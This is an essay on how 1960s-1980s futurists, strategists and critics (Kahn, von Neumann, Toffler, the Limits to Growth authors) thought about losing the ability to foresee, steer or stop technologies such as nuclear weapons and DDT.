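# Loss of control over technology in futurist thought from the 1960s to the 1980s

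## Who the futurists were and what they meant by control

Loss of control over technology is the condition in which people can no longer foresee, steer or stop the effects of a technology they have introduced. The fear is old, but it became a subject of study between the early 1960s and the late 1980s. Nuclear strategists, mathematicians, social critics and philosophers wrote about it, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, and they disagreed about what kind of control was being lost and who was losing it. Some thought that human judgement was not keeping up with human power. Others thought that technology was developing in a direction of its own, or that societies learn of harm only when they can no longer undo it. A few expected machines to act faster than anyone could correct them, and perhaps one day to build their own successors.

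Nuclear weapons were the most urgent example. From the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles that could reach each other's cities in about half an hour. Pesticides were a slower-acting example. Farmers and health services had sprayed DDT since the 1940s, but the public heard little about its effects on birds and fish until the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962. Automation was a less definite example, with computers taking over clerical work, factory control and, in air defence, part of the job of watching for an attack.

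### The rise of professional forecasting

Forecasting as a profession grew largely out of planning for nuclear war. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as a US Air Force project after the Second World War, employed mathematicians, physicists and economists to think through wars that nobody had fought. The historian Jenny Andersson writes in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012) that these researchers saw the future as a question of survival or annihilation.

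In 1964 two of them, Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, published a long-range forecast using what they called the Delphi method. They asked a panel of experts how likely certain developments were and when each might come. The list included nuclear war, chemical control of ageing, mining on the moon and computers as the most significant form of intelligence. They then showed the experts the majority view, asked them to reconsider and sent out the questionnaire again. Andersson observes that convergence among the experts came to count as accuracy. This is a weakness, since a panel can agree and be wrong. Helmer expected a theory of prediction to let people handle political problems as confidently as they handled physics and chemistry.

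Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist who had published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, preferred stories to questionnaires. In *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson describe his scenarios as plausible accounts of the future that exposed military planners' assumptions and made them face the possible consequences of their decisions. Kahn left RAND to found the Hudson Institute in the suburbs of New York, where he and his colleagues applied scenarios to population, economic growth and the balance between the great powers.

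Some of that work went to the Commission on the Year 2000. Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, proposed such a body to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in January 1964. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired it, the Carnegie Corporation funded it, and the members held their first full meeting in October 1965. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, contains their papers and much of their discussion. In it, Bell complained that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if nobody had foreseen them, when people had. He assigned Kahn's group to draw trend lines and "alternative worlds", while others, including the economist Wassily Leontief, wrote cautionary papers on forecasting itself. Bell conceded that no reliable method of prediction existed, even for technology,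 and said he wanted alternatives from which a society could choose.

Europe had its own institutes. Seefried's *Shaping Tomorrow's World* dates Futuribles, in Paris and Geneva, to 1961 and the Berlin Center for Futures Research to 1968.

In public, the futurists were cheerful. Time's *The Futurists*, a magazine essay on the new profession, reported a Harvard programme director's hunch that man "might now aspire to bliss". The same page reported that RAND's experts put the probability of a major war before the end of the century at 20%. This optimism and fear were closely linked. Andersson argues that even the forecasters who were surest of their methods worked from the idea of a threat nobody could foresee, and that they looked for a general theory of prediction because change had begun to frighten them.

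### Four groups, one of them called futurists

Forecasters were one of several groups that wrote about losing control of technology. Computer scientists and mathematicians came to the subject through their work on machines. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that machines could act too fast for their owners to correct them, and I. J. Good wrote about machines that would design better machines. Social critics such as Jacques Ellul in France and Langdon Winner in the United States examined the claim that technology determines its own development. Hans Jonas, the most important philosopher on this subject, asked what people owe to later generations when they cannot know what their own tools will do.

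Of these four groups, only the forecasters commonly called themselves futurists, though others used the word more broadly. In *The Futurists*, the journalist Alvin Toffler (1972) applied it to twenty-three people, including himself, and put the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the biologist Paul Ehrlich beside Kahn and Helmer. According to Andersson, his sensational treatment annoyed the professional forecasters, who were themselves divided. Ossip Flechtheim, who had coined "futurology" in the 1940s, wanted to take the future away from both Cold War blocs, and his wing of the field rejected the nuclear strategists' predictions. Seefried separates the empirical style of Helmer and Kahn from the "critical-emancipatory" style of Flechtheim and the writer Robert Jungk, and finds a third, more philosophical style in the French thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel.

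The main works, from all four groups, appeared in this order:

- 1960: Kahn, *On Thermonuclear War*; Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"
- 1962: Carson, *Silent Spring*
- 1964: Ellul, *The Technological Society* (in French, 1954)
- 1965: Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine"
- 1967: Kahn and Anthony Wiener (a Hudson Institute colleague, not the mathematician), *The Year 2000*
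- 1970: Lewis Mumford, *The Pentagon of Power*
- 1977: Winner, *Autonomous Technology*
- 1979: Jonas, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (in English, 1984)
- 1980: David Collingridge, *The Social Control of Technology*
- 1984: Charles Perrow, *Normal Accidents*
- 1986: K. Eric Drexler, *Engines of Creation*
- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*

### Forerunners

The hope of mastering nature and the fear of what mastery might bring are both much older than RAND. In 1799 the German philosopher Johann Fichte looked forward to a time of perfect prediction, when people would have done away with hurricanes and volcanoes. Moynihan (2019), in *Scientific progress could result in human extinction*, contrasts him with the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevskii, whose 1844 story "The Last Suicide" describes a future in which cities cover the whole earth and people have used up its resources. A demagogue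 persuades a despairing humanity to pile up its weapons and blow up the planet. The explosion is deliberate, but the growth that led to it was out of control. By 1914 H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a novel, *The World Set Free*, three decades before anyone built one.

Samuel Butler worried about machinery in general rather than weapons. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that people shape machines as natural selection shapes animals, by keeping and improving the ones that serve them best. They also keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would be to machines what intellect had been to humans, and more and more men spend their days tending machines. Butler expected the machines to treat their keepers kindly, since they would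 need people for repair and reproduction, much as a farmer needs his animals.

Butler's letter is half joking, but it ends with a serious argument. He proposes that people destroy every machine at once, and says that anyone who calls this impossible proves his point, because humans have already made something "beyond our power to destroy". People could shut down any single steam engine, but Butler's contemporaries could not give up engines altogether, and he thought they no longer wanted to. Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power*, as the artist Joost Rekveld notes in *darwin among the machines*, so at least one of the later critics read it closely.

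### Three abilities

Unlike Butler, whose test concerns stopping, Bell wanted society to be able to plan and guide the future. According to Daedalus, he wrote in his opening memorandum to the Commission that American society had no adequate means to "anticipate, plan for, guide, or 'invent' the future". He did not list stopping anything. He treated irreversibility only as a reason to hurry, since the cities had already sprawled and planners had to take the sprawl as given.

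Control, then, covers three abilities. People can foresee what a technology will do, at least well enough to act on. They can steer it, which means choosing among its possible uses and effects. And they can stop or reverse it once they dislike the result. (This is control over the effects of technology. Writers of the period also used the word for control over people, which is why Bell felt obliged to tell Time that the function of prediction was not to aid "social control" but "to widen the spheres of moral choice".)

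A society can keep one of these abilities and lose another. In the case of the spread of nuclear weapons, foresight outlasted the rest, since Kahn could see fairly clearly where the spread was leading but had no power to steer it. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) described in some detail what would follow if many states acquired the bomb, from blackmail to inadvertent war. He also saw that the problem would get harder to remedy with time. Before the weapons spread, small powers only have to refrain from acquiring them. Afterwards they have to give up what they hold, and inspectors have to find hidden stocks whose size no one can estimate. He thought the system would reach its breaking point in perhaps thirty or forty years.

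False missile warnings show the reverse case, in which people failed to foresee a problem but were able to stop it. On 9 November 1979 the North American air-defence command (NORAD) was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off before officers established that the attack was not real. NORAD's commander later admitted that no one could reproduce the precise failure. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describe another false warning on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in routine messages, and screens showed first 2 and then 200 incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the radars and satellites showed nothing,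 and commanders called off the alert. Engineers then changed the program to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June, as the defence secretary told the president in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

### What loss of control is not

Those alarms were contained accidents, in which something unexpected went wrong and people stopped it before it did serious harm. If every failure of foresight counted as loss of control, the phrase would cover even trivial household mishaps. The term is more useful when reserved for cases where no remaining ability compensates for the one that failed. Containment may depend on circumstances, though. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alerts could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, when officers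 would have been more nervous.

Deliberate misuse is different because the person using the technology controls it. A terrorist who sets off a bomb, for example, intends the effect and gets it. But the same act can be both misuse and loss of control, depending on who was supposed to be in charge. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, an American general skilfully exploits the command system to force his country into a war he thinks inevitable. The general is misusing the system, and his government has lost control of it.

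The remaining case is a bad result that people knowingly chose. A health ministry that sprays DDT against malaria, knows that birds will die, and could stop tomorrow has decided to accept that trade. Anyone who thinks the trade is terrible disagrees with the ministry's values.

### Two wars and a pesticide

A leader who deliberately orders a nuclear attack knows roughly what the weapons will do, chooses the targets, and could refrain. Starting a war this way is misuse or a terrible choice, so it falls outside the subject of this report. But the war that follows may involve a loss of control, and this can happen within the hour, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight and the enemy will answer. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, used Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as one of his examples. By the time Shute's war is badly out of hand,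 whoever is making the decisions lacks the organisation to stop it.

Schelling complicates what looks like the clearest case of lost control, a war started by a false alarm. He insisted that "accidents do not cause war", because decisions cause war and accidents only trigger those decisions. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, likewise expected the danger to come more from fallible human judgement than from defective weapons. A false-alarm war still differs from an ordinary bad decision, because the leader who launches intends to answer an attack when there is none. He has authority over his forces but does not understand what he is doing with them.

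Schelling explained why such a leader might not wait. If striking first brings a great advantage, each side fears that the other will do so and knows that the other has the same fear, so delay looks reckless. On 3 October 1979 a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, and William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. It was another false alarm. He later said that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither government would have to act on the first ambiguous signal. The ability to stop depends here on having enough time, which a country can gain or lose through decisions made long before an alarm.

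No one decides at any one moment to cause the harm a pesticide does, and nothing breaks down; the spray kills the insects it is meant to kill. Farmers control the dose and choose which crops to spray, but they do not foresee the damage, and because it builds up over years, they do not realize that they have failed to foresee it. Once the evidence is in, a government can act, as the United States did when it banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and spraying ends within a season. However, residues stay in soil and body fat for years, so a government that can stop the spraying still cannot quickly reverse its effects.

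The moral description also depends on who knows about the harm. If officials learn of it and let the spraying continue because they value the harvest more, the new damage is the same kind of case as the ministry's trade in birds. If a manufacturer finds the harm in its own tests and hides it, the manufacturer is guilty of misuse, while the farmers who trust the label still do not know about the harm. In either case, the poison already in the ground cannot be recovered.

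## Power that grows faster than the judgement to use it

Several writers thought the dangers of nuclear weapons and pesticides had a common cause, even though they call for different remedies. In their view, people were gaining power over nature faster than they were learning to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) made an early version of this argument in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the business magazine *Fortune*. One of his computers had been used to help build the hydrogen bomb, and he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when the essay appeared.

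### Running out of room

Von Neumann worried about technology that works, while most warnings about technology concern things that break. In his account, industrial progress consists of cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and an advance in any of them makes the others more effective. Large operations speed up as a result. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time rather than to finish the same work sooner, and each operation affected a larger part of the earth.

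From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industry spread into new territory and political units grew, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. Von Neumann called the room to expand a safety factor and thought the world had nearly exhausted it, since technological operations were approaching the size of the planet. The crisis therefore came from the lack of room rather than from accidents or human error, and more careful engineers could not have prevented it.

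His first evidence came from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to keep fighting after a major defeat, and only Russia was large enough to do so. Better aircraft and nuclear weapons then made Russia too small as well. He expected that existing nations would soon be as vulnerable as a country the size of Manhattan would have been to the weapons of 1900.

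He expected the climate to be next. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil, he wrote, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He also thought people could change climates on purpose, for instance by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field so that the ice reflected less sunlight and melted. This would cost about as much as building a railway system. No country could confine the effects to its own territory, because measures in the Arctic might alter the weather in temperate regions.

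Von Neumann thought that people would probably intervene in the climate within a few decades and that energy might by then be free, but neither has happened. His example of carbon dioxide has held up better. It also suits his argument better, because the people who burned coal did not intend to warm the planet.

Von Neumann rejected the idea of banning dangerous technologies and keeping the rest, because both depend on the same knowledge. Military secrecy, he noted, keeps classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years, whereas a ban would have to last. It would also have to cover the whole world, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. A world authority strong enough to enforce the ban would already have solved the international problems that made it necessary.

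The test ban treaty of 1963 is a partial counter-example. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed, without a world government, to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But France and China did not sign, and the three signatories kept their weapons and went on testing underground. This is about as much restraint as one would expect from von Neumann's argument.

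He offered "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" instead of a ban. This leaves everything to human judgement, and the only reason he gave to think that judgement would be good enough was that the species had come through earlier tests.

### Why judgement has to improve

Von Neumann's safety factor was space, and Kahn described another, delay, in his 1962 list of coming problems. To fight a conventional war, a government has to mobilise troops and move supplies, which limits how quickly a quarrel can turn violent. Nuclear weapons could remove this limit, so that even a dispute over fishing rights might begin with a warhead or two fired as a demonstration. Kahn imagined the price of a weapon falling to $100,000, which a dedicated middle-class fanatic could save up. He also imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines and cannot tell whose submarines they were.

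Kahn's thirty or forty years had passed by around the end of the century without the nuclear war he feared, but also without the general spread of nuclear weapons on which his list depended. About nine states have them today. Kahn had allowed for something like this, since he thought each small war or accident would press governments to reform the system, and he hoped they would correct it before anything worse happened.

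He and Anthony Wiener extended this worry beyond weapons in 1967, the year of their book *The year 2000*. In a shorter essay for Daedalus, they listed thirteen long-term trends in Western society. The list includes a growing capacity for mass destruction, an increasing tempo of change, education and scientific knowledge, but not better judgement. For the last third of the century they foresaw a "need for world-wide zoning ordinances and other restraints", but did not say who would enact them.

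The recurring argument in this work has three premises: power enlarges the effect of a single mistake, some effects are irreversible, and institutions gain power faster than they gain wisdom.

Suppose a government makes one serious mistake in every hundred decisions, and new technology doubles the damage from a typical mistake every ten years. The government then has to halve its error rate every ten years to keep the expected damage constant. After fifty years, it can make only one serious mistake in 3,200 decisions. The danger can therefore grow even while officials are improving, if they improve too slowly. The requirement is stricter when the damage is irreversible, because a government destroyed by a mistake cannot learn from it.

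It is hard to dispute that mistakes with nuclear weapons are getting larger and that some are final. Elsewhere this is less clear, because the growth that enlarges mistakes also pays for repairs. The claim about institutions is the most doubtful of the three. Kahn and Wiener supported it by arguing that the pace of change had made experience a poorer guide to policy. But in the same Daedalus essay, they wrote that almost all governments, capitalist and communist, seemed to be learning how to keep their economies stable and growing, a generation after the Great Depression. Economic policy, however, produces results every year, and a government can survive a recession and try again, whereas it cannot practise nuclear war. The premise is therefore most convincing where a society has few or no chances to learn.

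### Ten ways to go wrong

In *Ways To Go Wrong*, Kahn and Wiener list ten "pitfalls" to explain why capable people with good intentions keep making large mistakes. The list probably comes from *The Year 2000*, because the Hudson Institute links a Kahn and Wiener reprint to that book, and in the list they wonder how their own values will look by the year 2000.

The list begins with criteria that are too narrow. An official answers for his own department and judges decisions by their effect on it. When a new problem falls between departments, everyone may agree that it matters and still neglect it, because dealing with it is nobody's job. Only the president is responsible for the whole, and he has little time for anything that is not already urgent. When he does make a decision, he usually chooses among systems that other people have designed.

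Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, shows how this can happen. In the Commission's discussion in Daedalus, the political scientist Fred Iklé said that the government had adopted the programme to do something about the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it had put Israel far ahead in the nuclear field. Kahn replied that experts had predicted this and that the programme's promoters had never bothered to check. Harold Orlans thought the United States could not have delayed the spread by more than a year or two. If Orlans was right, the promoters' narrow view was a real failing but had little effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

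Kahn and Wiener wanted research organisations to act as a "lobby for the future" and argue for considerations that no department has a duty to raise. They worked for such an organisation, so they had an interest in making this argument, but it could still be correct.

Another pitfall is a choice that is sensible for each person but harmful for everyone together. When the price of wheat falls, a farmer may grow more of it to keep up his income. If other farmers do the same, the price falls further, and they may all end up selling at a loss. Two hostile countries would both be better off without an arms race, but neither can be sure of the other, so each may reasonably decide to arm. Bell's summary of the Commission's discussions, in Daedalus, includes an environmental example. Industry was taking so much fresh water from the rivers feeding Delaware Bay that the sea advanced, bringing a parasite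 that killed the oysters.

Better information alone would not have saved the oysters. A factory manager who understood the whole process would still have gained almost nothing by cutting his own use of water if the other factories did not cut theirs. The remedy for this pitfall is a collective rule, as Kahn and Wiener said of paying for parks and police. The lag in judgement can therefore lie in a society's lack of any way to choose as a whole, which can do it great harm even when every individual chooses well.

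A planner can also have good reason to think he understands a problem, yet have no sign from the available theory or data that something important is missing. Kahn and Wiener called this bad luck. In ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, the planner knows what he doesn't know. The oceanographer Roger Revelle described a case of this to the Commission, as recorded in Daedalus. He expected the air of 2000 to hold about 25% more carbon dioxide than the air of 1900, and he said that the resulting warming might be a few tenths of a degree or might be three or four degrees. Kahn and Wiener recommended keeping options open and putting off irrevocable decisions to guard against problems nobody has thought of. They admitted that a firm policy is sometimes better than a flexible one, and they offered no general rule.

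Another kind of bad luck is an unlikely event that happens even though the planner estimated its probability correctly. It may result from a combination of small accidents, any one of which the system could have handled. Kahn and Wiener's example was an accidental nuclear war. A 1% chance per year is easy to ignore in any one year, but over the thirty-three years they were forecasting, it adds up to about 28%. They therefore wanted planners to reduce the damage an accident would do as well as its likelihood.

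Kahn and Wiener thought the most important reason for bad long-run results was the difficulty of giving the future its proper weight. To discount a future loss is to count it for less than a present one, because it is distant or may never happen. They asked their readers to imagine a Virginia planter who wants to stop the slave trade in 1620, or in 1800, because there might be a civil war in 1861. They gave no figures, but at a discount rate of 5% a year, a million dollars of damage in 1861 would count for about $51,000 in 1800 and less than $8 in 1620.

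The people on the slave ships suffered the worst effects of the trade immediately, and the planter could leave these effects out of his calculation because they fell on someone else. Kahn and Wiener said that he might have opposed the trade on moral grounds, and that events would have proved him right about the consequences as well. They asked whether fixed moral rules might generally give better results than fallible estimates of consequences, and on many issues they found this persuasive. For major policy they still preferred the estimates, because conditions were changing too fast for inherited principles. This is odd, since rapid change was also their reason for distrusting experience.

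Another pitfall is that officials avoid thinking about fundamentals, and government committees can settle important matters with less care than a man takes over buying a suit. The people who carry out a programme are often not those who designed it, and may turn it into something else. Planners also rely on wrong models, such as the belief that foreign aid calms poor countries, when development usually disrupts them, and reformers who demand too much may get nothing.

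Some of what one generation calls loss of control is only its successors wanting something different. The medieval church would have fought the Renaissance harder if it had known that a secular Europe would follow, and Kahn and Wiener thought their own fears about affluence might look just as misplaced by 2000. People who inherit a secular Europe can still go back to church. A later generation has lost control only if it no longer has such a choice, as when it inherits a ruined climate.

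### A miscalculation in space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt. Scientists had calculated how far the belt would extend, how long it would last and what damage it might do. Glasser writes in *Nuclear Power, Rapid Technological Advancement, and Democratic Values* that these calculations were "grossly off". The radiation damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, launched the day after the test.

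Ira Glasser, a civil-liberties campaigner, was writing almost twenty years later. He relied on the biologist Barry Commoner, a critic of nuclear testing, and gave no figures, so his account does not show how large the error was. It does show that the experts had considered the belt but reached the wrong conclusion, so this was not an unknown issue in Kahn and Wiener's sense. That is more troubling than a complete surprise, because the usual advice is to consult experts before acting, and the government had done so.

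Glasser concluded that experts in general cannot predict the side effects of new technology with enough certainty. He also cited synthetic detergents, which manufacturers sold on a large scale before realising that the products did not biodegrade, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford's belief that nobody could make useful amounts of atomic energy. But a list of failures cannot show how often experts are right, and Rutherford was wrong about what a technology could do, not about its side effects.

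Glasser had a better argument about timing. Michael Faraday worked out the theory of electromagnetic induction in about 1830, and he and others built small generators almost at once. New York didn't have a commercial generator until about fifty years later, so scientists had time to learn about electricity before large numbers of people depended on it. They had no such time with Starfish, because the explosion itself was the test of the calculation.

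The damage was limited, however. The belt faded over the following years, and within thirteen months the three governments had signed the treaty that ended their tests in space. Fallout from atmospheric tests did more than Starfish to persuade them to negotiate. Even so, the episode is evidence against the premise that institutions are always slow to learn.

### The case against stopping

By the mid-1970s some environmentalists wanted the rich countries to stop growing. Kahn, Brown and Martel of the Hudson Institute replied that this would be more dangerous than carrying on. Their *Technology and the Faustian Bargain* refers back to chapters on energy, raw materials and food, so it may come from *The next 200 years*, the book they published for the American bicentennial of 1976. *Time* reported that futurists were dividing into "Malthusians", who expected shortages of everything except people,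 and "Cornucopians", who expected plenty, and counted the Hudson Institute among the Cornucopians.

In Goethe's play, Faust buys magical knowledge and power, then must keep moving from one project to the next or be damned forever. Kahn and colleagues attributed the comparison with modern technology to others but accepted much of it. They agreed that humanity probably could not stop voluntarily and safely, even if there were good reasons to. But they denied that there were good reasons, with some exceptions, such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

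Their argument is mainly about politics. Populations are growing, poor people want what rich people already have, and governments want wealth for their own security. Halting technical progress would mean frustrating all of them at once. The attempt would probably fail or provoke a disastrous reaction, and to succeed it would need extraordinarily repressive governments and probably a repressive international system. They also suspected the motives of the no-growth movement. Many of its members, they wrote, were already comfortable and saw no benefit to themselves in other people becoming richer.

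The point about the poor is strong and does not depend on anyone's motives. The point about repression is weaker. It applies to halting technology in general, but the authors extended it to any appreciable slowing without showing that a modest slowdown would need the same force. It also does not apply to a ban on one dangerous activity, as the test ban shows and as the authors conceded by making an exception for nuclear proliferation. Von Neumann would have objected to the exception, because he thought nobody could separate dangerous techniques from useful ones for long. The disagreement matters because selective restraint is the main alternative both to stopping and to carrying on regardless, and present calls to slow AI development face the same question of what exactly to restrain.

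Kahn also expected dangers to produce their own corrections. In an undated piece for the Hudson Institute, he quoted the judge Benjamin Cardozo's remark that "danger invites rescue", and said that economic and technological trends have a strong internal dynamic that people can change only slowly and with great difficulty. These ideas are in tension, because if a trend is that hard to change, the rescue has to begin long before the danger is obvious, and the pitfalls explain why it may not begin that early.

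### Five to one

Kahn and colleagues acknowledged some risk in carrying on. They put the odds at "five to one or better" that society would deal with all the serious long-term problems in due course, at a cost most people would accept. Those odds imply at most a one-in-six chance of failure, or about 17%.

Whether this is reassuring depends partly on what failure means. The authors were betting that *all* the serious problems would be solved at an acceptable cost, so they would lose if one problem went unsolved or if civilisation ended. The chance of catastrophe must therefore be lower than one in six, though they did not say by how much. A one-in-six risk would be excellent if failure meant a few badly polluted rivers, but most people would not choose to accept it for anything irreversible and worldwide.

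The authors answered that they did not believe any other practical policy was more likely to avoid a great tragedy. Their whole case depends on this comparison, but they gave odds only for the policy they favoured. Odds of five to one would be a good reason to carry on if a slower course had a one-in-three chance of failing, but a good reason to slow down if that chance were one in ten. Three years later, Hans Jonas faced much the same uncertainty and concluded that where the stakes are ultimate, the bad forecast should weigh more than the good one.

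The level of risk also depends on how long the bet lasts. If it covers the two hundred years in the book's title, a one-in-six chance of failure comes to less than a tenth of one per cent a year. If each generation has to make the bet again at the same odds, the chance that eight in a row will win is about 23%. The argument about growing power suggests that the bet does recur, and at worse odds each time unless judgement improves.

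Kahn, Brown and Martel called the figure their "best intuitive conclusion", so there is no calculation to check. They also had a reason to lean towards optimism. In *The First Task*, they wrote that a persuasive image of a good future is extremely important for morale, although they insisted they would promote only an image they believed to be true.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a review of the hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called "very likely" before 2000. The reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Kahn may also have been too sure at five to one, although predicting an invention is different from predicting whether society will cope with it. Some of the misses suggest less danger, since an invention that never arrives cannot get out of control. In many fields human power grew more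 slowly than Kahn and Wiener expected. Computers and communication were the exception, with about 80% of their forecasts correct.

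## Consequences discovered too late to correct

A government can correct a mistake only if it notices it in time. In the 1970s several writers argued that modern technology was making this harder, because people adopt new products quickly and the harm may take decades to appear. Even a competent planner with power over everything would make mistakes if he always learned of the harm twenty years late.

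### Future shock

Alvin Toffler popularized the subject with *Future Shock* (1970). He used the phrase for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He compared it to culture shock, but without the possibility of going home.

Some of his evidence concerned speed, including a Stanford Research Institute study of household appliances. Appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production. Those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television, took an average of eight.

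Toffler also cited evidence about health. The psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had scored events such as a divorce, a new job or a move by how much adjustment each required. Researchers collected scores from about 3,000 American sailors and recorded who fell ill at sea. Toffler reported that the highest-scoring tenth had one and a half to two times as much illness as the lowest-scoring tenth.

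The appliance study shows that products were spreading faster, and the sailor study shows that people with disrupted lives fell ill more often. Neither shows that the faster spread of products disrupts lives. The event with the most points on the scale is the death of a husband or wife, which modern medicine had made much rarer among the young. Harvey Brooks, dean of engineering at Harvard, took almost the opposite view to Toffler's in *Technology and Values*, a 1972 conference paper. He thought that values had recently been changing faster than technology, and that much of the discontent came from expectations that neither technology nor institutions could meet.

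Toffler had a better point about politics. Time quoted him as writing that, when change is rapid, a democracy without "the ability to anticipate condemns itself to death". He proposed a "technology ombudsman", a public agency that would investigate complaints about new technology, and he wanted innovations screened before their release. But stress among individuals does not explain why a society that discovers a harm cannot stop it. An explanation appeared two years later.

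### Overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used the computer model World3 to work out what happens when growth continues on a finite planet. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, businessmen and officials.

World3 has five main variables: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Population and capital drive the others, because each feeds its own growth. More people have more children, who become parents in turn. Factories make machines, and some of the machines go into new factories. These positive feedback loops produce exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage each year. In the mid-1960s, world industrial output was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in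 ten years, and population by about 2%.

Negative feedback loops work against growth, and some get stronger as growth continues. A larger population leaves less food for each person, which raises the death rate. Pollution from industry shortens lives and reduces harvests. As miners exhaust the richest ores, industry must spend more of its capital to get the same amount of metal. The model has about a hundred links like these, but it leaves out countries, wars and epidemics. It also treats all long-lived pollutants as one pollutant and all minerals and fuels as one resource.

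In the "standard run", Meadows and colleagues assumed that people would go on behaving as they had since 1900. Population and industry grow until industry needs enormous amounts of the resources it has been depleting. More and more capital then goes into mining, until too little remains to replace worn-out machines. Industry collapses, along with the farms and hospitals that depend on it for fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a time, then falls as people die from lack of food and medical care. All this happens before 2100, though Meadows and colleagues said the exact dates were meaningless and only the general pattern of overshoot followed by collapse was significant.

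Growth overshoots because negative feedback loops act late. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement. Some carcinogens take 20 years to produce symptoms. Meadows and colleagues compared the situation to driving blindfolded while following a passenger's instructions, which is safe only if the driver goes slowly.

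A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose industry releases 100 tonnes of a chemical this year, releases grow by 7% a year, and each year's release does its harm 20 years later. By the time doctors see the effects of this year's 100 tonnes, industry is releasing about 387 tonnes a year. Even if the government bans the chemical that day, the harm keeps rising for another 20 years, to nearly four times the level that prompted the ban. If officials spend ten years arguing first, it rises to more than seven times that level. If releases had been growing by only 1% a year, an immediate ban would have held the increase to 22%.

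Meadows and colleagues also modelled DDT, which passes from the air into the sea, then into plankton, fish and people. In their simulation, the world starts to reduce its use of DDT in 1970 and reaches zero in 2000. The amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Some of that lag comes from the gradual phase-out, since people are still spraying DDT throughout those years. In Lake Michigan, DDT levels in fish fell sharply within a few years of the bans around 1970. A lake is much smaller than an ocean, but the comparison suggests that a government can shorten at least part of the delay by acting faster.

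The Limits to Growth then tested whether technology would prevent the collapse. With twice the resources, pollution stopped growth instead. When recycling and pollution controls were added, cutting both the need for new resources and pollution to a quarter, food ran out. Growth still ended before 2100 when crop yields were also doubled and everyone had perfect birth control, because industry that doubles every ten years cancels a fourfold improvement in twenty years.

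The Limits to Growth (1972) reported that its computer model avoided collapse only if the growth of both population and capital stopped early. When stabilising policies began in 2000 instead of 1975, the simulated population used about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

### The Sussex critique

Economists attacked the book at once. Three of them called it "an empty and misleading work" in the *New York Times*, according to Pacific Standard's *The Fallacy of Endless Economic Growth*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* judges the University of Sussex rebuttal the most carefully argued. In *Thinking about the future* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues at Sussex examined the model one part at a time.

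Critics complained that many of the relationships in the model behind *The Limits to Growth* had little evidence behind them. On the links between pollution, farming and industry, they wrote that "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". Meadows and colleagues had almost no global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, for example, so they guessed that ten times as much pollution would make hardly any difference and that a hundred times as much would make a great deal. They had tried other curves and found that the general pattern stayed the same. This is a fair defence of one guess, but it does not show what happens if several guesses are wrong together.

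The two groups disagreed more deeply about technical progress. The MIT researchers had added improvements as single steps, such as a fourfold cut in pollution starting in 1975. The Sussex researchers thought progress should be continuous, and when they added it to every part of the model, it postponed the catastrophes indefinitely. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, quotes MIT's reply that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once a modeller introduces "exponential technologies". MacNeil, a historian of innovation research, sides with MIT. He argues that the Sussex group demanded precise data from its opponents while taking its own faith in innovation for granted.

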